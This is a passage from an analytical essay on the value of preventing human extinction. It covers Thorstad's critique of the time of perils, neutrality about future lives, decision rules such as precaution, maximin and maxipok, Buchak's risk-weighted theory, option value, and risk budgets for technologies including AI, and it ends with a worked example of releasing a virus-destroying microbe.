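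fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

The first part covers the dangerous centuries and is at most fv. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of safety, and it can be enormous. The table gives the value of a 10% cut when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% a century.

| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
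| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

(The text of Thorstad's draft gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula and the draft's own table both give 16.)

The far future adds greatly to the value of prevention only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first person has a 64% chance of surviving and should spend a lot to improve it. The second will almost certainly die whatever happens today, and would do better to enjoy the time left. At a 20% risk per century, humanity's chance of surviving fifty centuries is about 1 in 70,000.

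Kosonen roughly estimates that a $10,000 donation has a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing an AI catastrophe and a 1 in 50 trillion chance of preventing a pandemic. At Thorstad's benchmark of $100 per year of life, the same money spent on malaria nets buys about 100 years. To show where the far future matters, the table multiplies Kosonen's estimates by the years of life at stake, counting 800 billion for each century.

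| What counts | AI donation, years of life | Pandemic donation, years of life |
|---|---|---|
| This century only | 80 | 0.02 |
| All centuries, constant 20% risk | 400 | 0.08 |
| Two perilous centuries, then 0.1% | 64,000 | 13 |
| Two perilous centuries, then 0.01% | 640,000 | 130 |

On these figures, the donation to AI safety roughly matches malaria nets even without counting the far future. The donation against pandemics matches them only if the danger soon falls almost to zero. But Kosonen's probabilities are guesses, and a tenfold error in them would matter more than the choice between the first two rows.

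### Reasons to expect safety

Thorstad doubts that the risk of catastrophe will fall. People who think the risk is high usually attribute it to new technology, and later technology will be more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise. Economists have suggested why richer societies might buy enough protection, but even in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation the period of high risk, or "time of perils", lasts for centuries.

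Another hope is that humanity will grow wiser. The astronomer Carl Sagan blamed the danger on our power outrunning our wisdom, and Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad tries to estimate how much unity could achieve. If a country with 5% of the world's people cared about everyone instead of only its own people, its reason to prevent extinction would become at most twenty times as strong. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis requires a fall in risk several orders of magnitude larger than that. His comparison is only suggestive, because concern and risk need not change in proportion. For example, a modest increase in unity could remove most of the danger if it led governments to give up a weapon that each had kept for fear of the others.

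Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but natural hazards make up less than a thousandth of the total risk in Ord's estimates. A colony on Mars might not escape a hostile AI or an engineered disease carried by travellers. Settling other star systems would give better protection, since a disaster would take years to spread between them, but it will be thousands of years before people live around many stars.

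Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the time of perils by managing every other danger. *Charting the precipice* lists four premises this argument needs: a high risk now, an AI that can greatly reduce the other risks, a future worth having, and a moral theory that gives weight to how large that future is. Each premise is controversial, and the essay suggests a low credence that all four are true.

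### Errors in the multiplication

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad also criticises how others have calculated the value of prevention. Bostrom's cut of one in a hundred million is larger than it sounds, because it applies to the cumulative risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century must be no more than about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). Someone who starts from a risk of 20% a century would have to reduce it by a factor of about a hundred thousand, and keep it that low through future centuries over which nobody alive today has any control.

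A second mistake is to ignore the dangers that a programme does not address. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological extinction by 1%. They assumed that humanity would otherwise live for a million years with a population of ten billion. If the biological risk is 2% a century, the programme costs about 12 cents per year of life saved. But people saved from a pandemic can still die in a later catastrophe. With a total risk of 20% a century, Thorstad's correction raises the cost to $50. If the programme reduces the risk only in this century, the cost rises to $250, more than the $100 benchmark for malaria nets.

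The correction is large because Thorstad assumes a high total risk. If the total risk were 1% a century and biological risk made up half of it, the one-century programme would save a year of life for about $50, making it more cost-effective than the benchmark.

The third mistake is to assume that humanity will fill whatever space it has, as Bostrom does in his estimate of a billion people for a billion years and others do in similar estimates. Demographers expect the population to peak by about 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then fall. Thorstad cites the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who calculated that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. With 30 billion future lives at stake, Bostrom's reduction in risk of one in a hundred million would save 300 lives on average instead of a hundred million.

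That projection also affects Parfit's comparison. If populations do not grow back after a disaster, a war that kills 99% of people also prevents most later births, so its long-run effects are closer to those of extinction. But the projection assumes that fertility stays constant for a very long time. At 1.66 births per woman, eight billion people would dwindle to around ten million within about a thousand years, and nobody knows how people in such an empty world would feel about having children. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling even in the groups with the most children, and that children do not always inherit their parents' views on family size. These points make a recovery uncertain but do not rule it out.

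Even if humanity settles space, how much the far future adds to the case for prevention depends on how quickly settlers spread. Tarsney compared ordinary health spending with an attempt to prevent extinction, assuming that humanity will expand through space at a tenth of the speed of light. The attempt to prevent extinction was the better option if the later risk was below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad changed one assumption, having settlers spend a thousand years building up each new planet before moving on, and the limit fell to about 0.15%.

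### Is a small chance of safety enough?

Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis probably false in his 2022 paper, but in the later version he finds the arguments for it inconclusive. In *Rule high stakes in, not out*, Richard Yetter-Chappell replies that an improbable hypothesis can still determine the decision. Suppose someone gives a 10% credence to two perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% per century, and a 90% credence to a constant risk of 20% per century. If v is the value of one century, the first possibility contributes 16v to the value of cutting this century's risk by 10%, and the second contributes 0.09v. With a credence of only 1 in 1,600, the first possibility would contribute as much as the constant-risk model does at full credence.

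Uncertainty about the level of a constant risk would not have this effect, because a 10% cut is worth 0.1v at every level. The effect depends on the chance that the risk will fall, so *X-risk agnosticism* recommends spreading credence over futures where it does. In *How to neglect the long term*, the philosopher Wilkinson finds Chappell's counter-argument persuasive.

A lower constant risk can still make a programme more valuable if the programme removes a fixed amount of risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests that the yearly risk may be far below 0.1%, perhaps 0.01%. At 0.01%, removing 0.1 percentage points of this century's risk would be worth about 0.1v, compared with 0.01v at 0.1%.

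In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, published in December 2025, Thorstad replied to Chappell that he sees no reason to start from a credence of 1% in the hypothesis that yields the largest values. That hypothesis combines the claims that risk is now very high, that it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for a million years or more. Most detailed stories about the distant future must be very improbable, since only one of them can be true. For example, Thorstad would give a probability below 10^−100 to a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever.

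He also warns that repeating the move quickly shrinks the expected value. If 160v has to be multiplied by a one-in-ten credence that the danger will pass, another that the population will stay large and another that the ethical theory behind the calculation is right, only 0.16v remains.

In the comments, Chappell replied that he had meant his 1% only to illustrate how expected value works, and that the time of perils is far more credible than the carols. He is right that doubts about the arguments for safety do not justify treating the probability of safety as zero. Putting that probability below 1 in 1,600 would require a positive reason to think the risk will stay high. But 10% needs an argument too, as Thorstad points out, and few of the published arguments explain how the risk would fall a thousandfold.

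Other replies depend on much larger numbers. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, gives a 0.01% chance to a future with 10^52 happy people, for an expected total of 10^48. None of Thorstad's corrections could make much difference to a figure that large, but anyone who rejects fanaticism can refuse to rely on it. The 10% credence in safety involves no such tiny probability.

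### Dangers that come once

The constant-risk model treats every danger as a state risk. If most of the danger comes from a single transition, prevention is worth far more. Suppose humanity will develop one technology with a 20% chance of causing extinction, and will face a risk of 0.01% a century afterwards. Survival is then worth about 10,000v. Cutting the transition risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is therefore worth about 200v.

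When nobody knows the date of the transition, averaging over the possible dates can make a one-time danger look permanent. Suppose the transition carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and has a 10% chance of happening in each century until it does. The risk is then 2% in the coming century and still about 0.8% in the tenth. The total can never exceed 20%, whereas a constant risk of 2% a century would eventually destroy every civilisation.

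The argument works only if the dangerous transitions eventually end. If each century brought a new technology with its own 20% risk, the value of prevention would fall back to 0.1v. The value would also be much lower if the transition left a lasting danger behind, as the first atomic bombs did.

How long the protection lasts also matters. A law may survive only until the next government, while a shield against asteroids could work for thousands of years. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to cover such differences. In one example, the risk is 0.2229% a year for a century, or about one in five in total, and then 0.01% a year until the world ends after 10,000 years. Halving the risk for five years is worth about 29 years of human life at its present value. If the risk stayed at the higher level forever, the same protection would be worth only 2.5 years.

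### Can anyone foresee the effects?

All these calculations assume that people know which actions reduce the risk. Philosophers use "cluelessness" for the worry that we cannot foresee the distant effects of our actions. Hilary Greaves distinguishes a harmless form from a serious one. In the harmless form, an act such as helping a stranger across the road may change whom the stranger meets, who is born and, centuries later, who starts a war. But it is just as likely to prevent a war, so these possibilities cancel. In the serious form, we have specific reasons to expect both good and bad lasting effects, and nobody knows how to weigh those reasons against each other.

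Some measures meant to prevent extinction could make it more likely. A system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, and Thorstad reports that Ord and others think deflection research could therefore increase the danger.

Suppose the best available evidence shows only that a programme's effect on this century's risk lies between a cut of 0.2 percentage points and a rise of 0.1. If two perilous centuries are followed by a risk of 0.01%, the programme's value ranges from a gain of 16v to a loss of 8v. Someone who could assign one probability to each outcome could calculate an average, but a commenter on *Rule high stakes in, not out* objects that the evidence may not justify any single set of probabilities. Without a single set, a person has no settled preference for or against the programme, and adding a small certain benefit to one option would not create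 one. A more valuable future makes this problem worse because it increases both the possible gain and the possible loss.

This worry has less force where the mechanism is well understood. Monitoring sewage for new diseases, for example, seems unlikely to raise the risk of extinction by as much as it lowers it. Extinction is also permanent, while most distant effects can fade or be reversed. It is harder to foresee whether the future would be good, and if it held more suffering than happiness, a longer future would be worse.

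### Do people who never exist lose anything?

Thorstad's models count every additional good life as a gain. Philosophers such as Jan Narveson and Johann Frick have defended the view, often called neutrality, that there is no moral reason to create people just because they would be happy. Anyone who accepts this can set aside even 10^52 future lives, because a person who is never born is not worse off. On this view, the second war in Parfit's comparison is worse than the first mainly because it kills another 1% of the people alive.

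Many people believe extinction would be worse than the deaths it caused, and they can explain why without assuming that creating lives has value. Extinction would also leave every shared project unfinished and end every culture and family. Those losses matter to people alive now and do not grow in proportion to the number of centuries that might have followed.

Neutrality also faces a difficulty. It implies that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse, and that the same is true if that person's life would be even better. If "neither better nor worse" means "equally good", the two additions must be equally good, yet the second is plainly better. Defenders can answer that the worlds with and without the person are impossible to compare, rather than equally good. They must also decide how to treat miserable lives. If creating a miserable person is bad but creating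 a happy one is not good, the lives in a long future can only make the outcome worse, and extinction would prevent that harm.

The choice between these views matters most for measures that help few people alive today, such as the permanent underground colonies that failed Shulman and Thornley's test. If such colonies lowered this century's risk of extinction by one percentage point, they would be worth 80v to someone who counts future lives and expects two perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% per century. They would be worth only 0.05v if the risk stayed at 20%.

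## Which rules for decision guard against ruin, and what do they cost?

If extinction is treated as one very large loss to weigh against other gains and losses, the case for preventing it depends on the size of that loss, which people disagree about by many orders of magnitude. Some philosophers and risk analysts prefer rules that give survival special status. These rules depend less on how the future is valued, but each sometimes leads to a worse choice, and a few can make extinction more likely.

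### A good bet that ends in ruin

Suppose a gambler stakes all her money on every round of a game that she wins 95% of the time. A win adds 10% to her money and a loss takes all of it. Each round raises her wealth by 4.5% on average, so if she cares only about expected wealth, she'll keep playing. After 100 rounds, her expected wealth is 82 times her original stake, but there is a 99.4% chance that she has nothing. The average is high because in the 1 in 169 chance that she wins every round, she ends up with almost 14,000 times her original stake.

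She could avoid ruin by betting less, such as 45% of her money each time. With 95 wins and 5 losses, she would then finish with more than three times what she started with.

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) apply the gambler's problem to society. Someone who accepts a tiny chance of ruin because it looks reasonable once has the same reason to accept it again, and with enough repetitions ruin is certain. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

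The mathematics does not fully support that conclusion. Ruin is certain only if the exposures never end and the risk does not shrink. People would have to take a 1 in 10,000 risk about 6,900 times before ruin became more likely than not. Someone who expects to take ten such risks can add them up and decide whether a total risk of 0.1% is acceptable.

Humanity's position also differs from the gambler's. It cannot stake 45% of its survival, though it can sometimes confine an experiment to a place from which harm cannot spread. It also cannot avoid risk altogether, as a gambler can by not betting, because refusing one technology leaves every other danger in place. And a casino receives the average result of many bets, whereas the world has only one history. Having only one history removes one reason for relying on expected value, but some defences of it concern the consistency of a person's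 preferences and apply even to a single choice.

### Judging by the worst outcome

Under maximin, the simplest cautious rule, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule doesn't use probabilities, which is an advantage when nobody can estimate them.

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is absurd if applied to every decision. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone with a dull job in New York who is offered a much better one in Chicago but would have to fly there. The plane might crash, so under maximin she should keep the dull job, however small the chance of a crash.

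In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed using maximin only under conditions that he adapted from John Rawls:

- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about anything they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.

Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic, so that people cannot block any project they like by inventing a danger. Mirror bacteria fit these conditions well. Nobody knows how likely a disaster would be, there is a plausible way it could become global, and chemists can make useful mirror molecules without making a whole organism. A cheap new source of energy would fit poorly, because billions of people would care a lot about the gains.

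*There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to Gardiner, disputes that any single principle matches people's intuitions about caution. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation do better together, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong.

A more basic problem is that maximin treats an option with a 50% chance of extinction the same as one with a 0.01% chance, because their worst outcomes are the same. The rule helps only when some option eliminates the risk of extinction, and no option does because other dangers remain.

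### Precaution, and its own dangers

Taleb and colleagues defend a precautionary principle. If people suspect that an action could severely harm health or the environment worldwide, nobody should take it until its proponents have shown with near-certainty that it is safe.

Nassim Taleb and his coauthors limit the precautionary principle to harm that could spread through a whole system and be irreversible, and leave other dangers to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They exclude crossing the road because one pedestrian's death does not cause everyone else's. They also exclude small-scale nuclear power, since scientists have studied its risks extensively and an accident stays local. They include genetically modified crops because these can crossbreed with wild plants and farmers grow the same few varieties over enormous areas.

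The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precaution can also be dangerous. A ban on a new drug protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with the disease. A rule that forbids every action that might do serious harm will often forbid doing nothing as well.

Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. This is a good answer for the drug, since even many deaths from an untreated disease would not end humanity, but the reply fails when both choices carry a risk of ruin. Suppose a technology has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction but would remove a 0.5% chance of extinction from other causes. Refusing it as a precaution would leave the total risk about 0.4 percentage points higher than adopting it.

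Their argument that ruin does infinite harm makes this problem worse. They reason that ruin lasts forever, so its harm adds up to infinity over all future time, and no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. But then accepting the technology and refusing it both have infinite expected harm, so nobody can say which is better, even though one is five times as dangerous.

They do offer a way to reduce the conflict. Because an intervention meant to prevent one disaster may introduce another, they prefer to remove the source of the danger or build barriers that stop harm from spreading. This is a sensible default for dangers that people create, but stopping an approaching asteroid requires intervention.

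The principle also depends on who decides that a suspicion is reasonable. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that the genetically modified crops then on sale were less safe to eat than ordinary ones. Taleb and colleagues had already argued that a record without disaster is weak evidence of safety unless it is very long. By that standard, hardly any evidence that scientists could collect within a lifetime would be enough to judge a new crop safe.

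### Maximising the chance of an acceptable future

Bostrom's "maxipok" rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Because the rule compares probabilities, it can be applied when both using and rejecting a technology carry a risk of catastrophe. It would accept the technology in the last example because the technology lowers the overall risk.

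The rule is based on the idea that survival may be worth so much more than anything else at stake that other benefits hardly matter. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, traces the rule to Bostrom's earlier view that existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who are neutral about risk and want the largest possible total of wellbeing.

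Maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of an acceptable outcome, ignores how good that outcome would be. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* describes a hypothetical strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but would be authoritarian and make the whole future 5% less valuable. If the future without this government would be worth 100 barring extinction, creating the government lowers expected value from 99 to 95. Maxipok still favours creating it, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. The government would raise expected value only if the loss were below 1%.

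In a forum discussion of *Against Maxipok*, one commenter replies that maxipok is a heuristic, so it makes little sense to call it false. Bostrom described it as at best a rule of thumb. It is then more useful to ask how often it leads to good decisions. It should do well when the acceptable futures are about equally good, and badly when a tiny reduction in risk requires a very large sacrifice. Taken literally, it would require people to give up half their income to lower the risk by one part in a trillion, provided their poverty did not create new dangers.

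### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Maximin ranks options only by their worst possible outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory in which people can give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the rest. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (Buchak, 2023) separates two reasons for caution. One is that people cannot assign precise probabilities to outcomes, so they decide as though the odds were unfavourable. The other is risk avoidance, which can lead someone to prefer the safer option even when the odds are known. Buchak concludes that risk avoidance provides the better basis for the precautionary principle.

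In her theory, the value of a gamble with two outcomes is

worst + R(p) × (best − worst)

where p is the chance of the better outcome and R is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. If R(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If R(p) = p^1.5, a 50% chance of the better outcome counts as only 35%. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, uses the example of a birdwatcher who enjoys each new species equally. With this attitude to risk, she would rather be sure of seeing 36 new species than have a 50% chance of seeing 100. Many people would find that reasonable.

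When extinction is the worst possibility, the effect is modest. A 1% chance of it gets a weight of about 1.5%, which makes prevention worth about 50% more. But Pettigrew points out that extinction may not be the worst possibility. His model has four futures, which he values in years of extremely happy life. The last column applies an exponent of 1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight after allowing for risk |
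|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10^11 | 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one but gets only about a fifth as much weight. Preventing extinction makes both slightly more likely. By expected value, a donation that cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 would be worth about a billion years of extremely happy life. For someone this averse to risk, the same donation does more harm than good, and hastening extinction is better than doing nothing.

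Pettigrew does not say whether we should accept this. He expects many readers to treat it as a reason to reject the model's ethical assumptions, which measure a future's value by its total pleasure minus its total pain.

Pettigrew also argues that the conclusion may apply to people who aren't averse to risk. He imagines hikers roped together on a mountain, whose leader must decide whether to go on. If she falls, everyone falls with her. Five of the eight hikers would take the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because the wishes of cautious people deserve extra weight when others might be harmed. Buchak goes further and thinks that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* explains that she would apply this especially to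 decisions that mainly affect future people, such as those about the climate.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) give several replies in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*. One is that the leader may have to turn back because she should not expose people to serious harm without their consent, whatever their attitudes to risk. Another is that our choices affect which people will exist. Suppose a couple can have a child now, who would grow up cautious and face a gamble between a very good life and a very bad one. Or they can wait and have a different child, who would love risk and be sure of a merely satisfactory life. If the couple must follow the attitude of whichever child they have, either choice will be wrong by the attitude of the child it produces.

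Their practical objection is stronger. Anyone who fears a long, miserable future can work directly against permanent tyranny, war and poverty, which would also benefit people alive today. People will not voluntarily stop having children, so hastening extinction would probably require war or disease, which could make a miserable future more likely.

The model is also very sensitive to its numbers. If the miserable future had a probability of 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 10 million, the same attitude to risk would favour preventing extinction. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten. A reader of *Longtermism, risk, and extinction* accepts the argument for people who are risk-averse enough but rejects extending it to everyone else.

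### Keeping options open

The prospect of learning more is another reason for caution. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. They showed that even someone with no aversion to risk has a reason to wait, because they could still build later if what they learned favored it.

Suppose an irreversible project has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 60. Starting it now has an expected value of 3. Suppose also that waiting five years would reveal whether the project is safe but reduce the gain to 9.5. People would then go ahead only if it was safe, so the expected value of waiting is 90% × 9.5, or 8.55. Keeping the option open is therefore worth 5.55 more than starting now. If people learned nothing in those five years, waiting would only make the project less valuable.

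In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this to a technology that every sector could adopt. It might turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors might then be unable to give it up. In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster lowers that chance, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40.

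In the model, the best policy is to adopt the new technology in a few sectors first and spread it as confidence grows. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%. Adoption should start more slowly for a better technology because its greater power also makes misuse more damaging.

People also learn by using a technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by doing, which risks irreversible harm, with learning by waiting, which delays the benefits. It recommends that a regulator cap how far a firm can expand the technology in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. In the model, this gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm privately knows and however much it stands to gain. It is also the only policy with this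 guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

These models are less useful when the loss could be total. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger over time even if nobody uses the technology, and that the damage grows with the number of sectors using it. If a single use could destroy everything, starting in a few sectors would be little safer than starting in all of them. Waiting can also remove options. If people postpone an asteroid defence until they are sure they need it, it may be too late to use it. Other risks also continue during any delay, and a decision to wait has to account for them.

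### Limits and budgets

Regulators often set a limit on risk first and weigh costs and benefits only below it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, whoever creates the risk must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

Aviation regulators limited the probability of each fault that could destroy an airliner to about one in a billion per hour of flight. They based this limit on the accident record. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore allowed new designs one serious accident from such faults per ten million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible faults that could each destroy it,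 and divided the allowance equally among them.

Risk limits for recoverable accidents are far too loose for a total loss. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for severe damage to a reactor's core. If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors ran exactly that risk, the probability of at least one such accident in a century would be about 99%.

Some risk limits become stricter as the number of possible deaths rises. The Dutch guideline for dangerous factories allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills at least 10 people, and 1 in 10 million for one that kills at least 100. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes the limit a hundred times stricter. Extended to eight billion deaths, the guideline would allow a yearly probability of less than 1 in 10^22, which no safety argument could credibly establish.

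A limit on existential risk therefore has to be a deliberate choice. Suppose the world accepts a total risk of 1% over a century. That allows about 0.01% a year, or 0.01% for each of 100 projects. One project with a risk of 0.5% would use half the total and leave about 0.005% for each of the other 99. With 1,000 projects, an equal share would be only 0.001% each.

The budget also has to cover existing dangers. The superforecasters' median estimate of a 1% risk of extinction by 2100 would use it up before any new project started. Only projects that did not add to the total risk could then go ahead. Limiting each project's own risk can therefore be a mistake, because the limit would reject a project that carried a 0.02% risk but removed a 0.5% risk from something else.

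Proposals for AI allow much more risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports a suggestion by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to let each leading AI company run an existential risk such as 1% a month. At that rate, one company would use up the century's risk budget in a month. If five companies each ran the full risk independently for a year, the chance of a catastrophe would be 45%.

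Even such a loose limit could be hard to meet. The paper sets out a scenario in which the most advanced AI system, without new safety research, would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Researchers would need to halve the danger almost six times, which would take about 17 months if a company used all its computing power for safety research. Development can last at most 30 months before a rival catches up. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could meet both the limit and the deadline. If it is productive enough, one way to meet both is to do only safety research at first and then develop AI at the original pace. In the least favourable case where this works, an 8% chance of catastrophe remains, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

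### Who sets the budget?

A company that creates an existential risk bears very little of it. If it has 10,000 employees and its project has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, the expected toll is 10 deaths among them and 8 million worldwide. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt a dangerous technology too early when they bear only part of the damage. They suggest a tax equal to the expected harm a firm imposes on others, or a ban on the most dangerous uses until the technology has proved fairly safe.

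A tax can work because a company pays it before any disaster. The threat of a lawsuit cannot deter a company from risking extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. Even after a smaller disaster, a company can pay only as much as it owns.

If each of the 193 members of the United Nations allowed its own companies a 1% risk of catastrophe over the century, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 86%. A global limit on risk would have to be divided among countries, and every country would want a larger share. Countries with no dangerous projects would bear the risk without receiving most of the profits, so they have a strong claim to a say in setting the limit. So do future people, but somebody alive today would have to speak for them.

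The hikers' case suggests that majority support is not enough when a large minority objects to a serious danger. But if any country could veto any risk, one government could block a project that made everyone safer. A workable compromise might require broad agreement on the total risk allowed, with outside assessors judging how much of it each project uses. The assessors would need to be independent of the companies and governments that hope to benefit.

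### One technology under every rule

Imagine a microbe that destroys dangerous viruses and spreads around the world by itself. The chance that a pandemic causes extinction is 0.01% a year, or about 1% over the century, and the microbe would cut that risk by four fifths. Releasing it now would carry a 2% chance that the microbe itself causes extinction, but ten years of safe, contained testing first would reduce this to 0.1%.

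Suppose a century without the microbe is worth 100, releasing it now would add 5 by preventing ordinary illness, and releasing it after ten years would add 4.5. Extinction is worth 0. The last column uses Buchak's theory with an exponent of 1.5.

| Option | Risk of extinction | Value if humanity survives | Expected value | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release it now | 2.2% | 105 | 102.7 | 101.6 |
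| Test it, then release it | 0.4% | 104.5 | 104.1 | 103.9 |
| Never release it | 1.0% | 100 | 99.0 | 98.5 |

Testing first is best by expected value, risk-weighted value and maxipok. It also keeps the option of abandoning the microbe if the tests go badly, and it fits within a total risk budget of 1%. The precautionary principle of Taleb and colleagues would probably forbid the release even after testing, because a 0.1% chance of ruin is too high to count as near-certain safety. So would a limit of 0.01% per project. Following either rule would leave humanity with more than twice the extinction risk of testing the microbe and then releasing it. Maximin gives no answer, because every option could end in extinction.

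Releasing the microbe now is not the best option under any of the rules. Expected value still ranks it above never releasing the microbe, while maxipok ranks it last, so someone who had no chance to test would have to choose between the rules.

Maxipok and expected value also disagree if testing is less effective. Suppose ten years of tests reduced the microbe's own risk only to 1%. Testing and then releasing it would carry a total risk of 1.3%, so maxipok would favour never releasing it. Over one century, releasing it after the tests would still have the higher expected value, at 103.2 compared with 99. But if survivors could expect more than about fifteen further centuries, each worth 100, expected value would also favour never releasing it.
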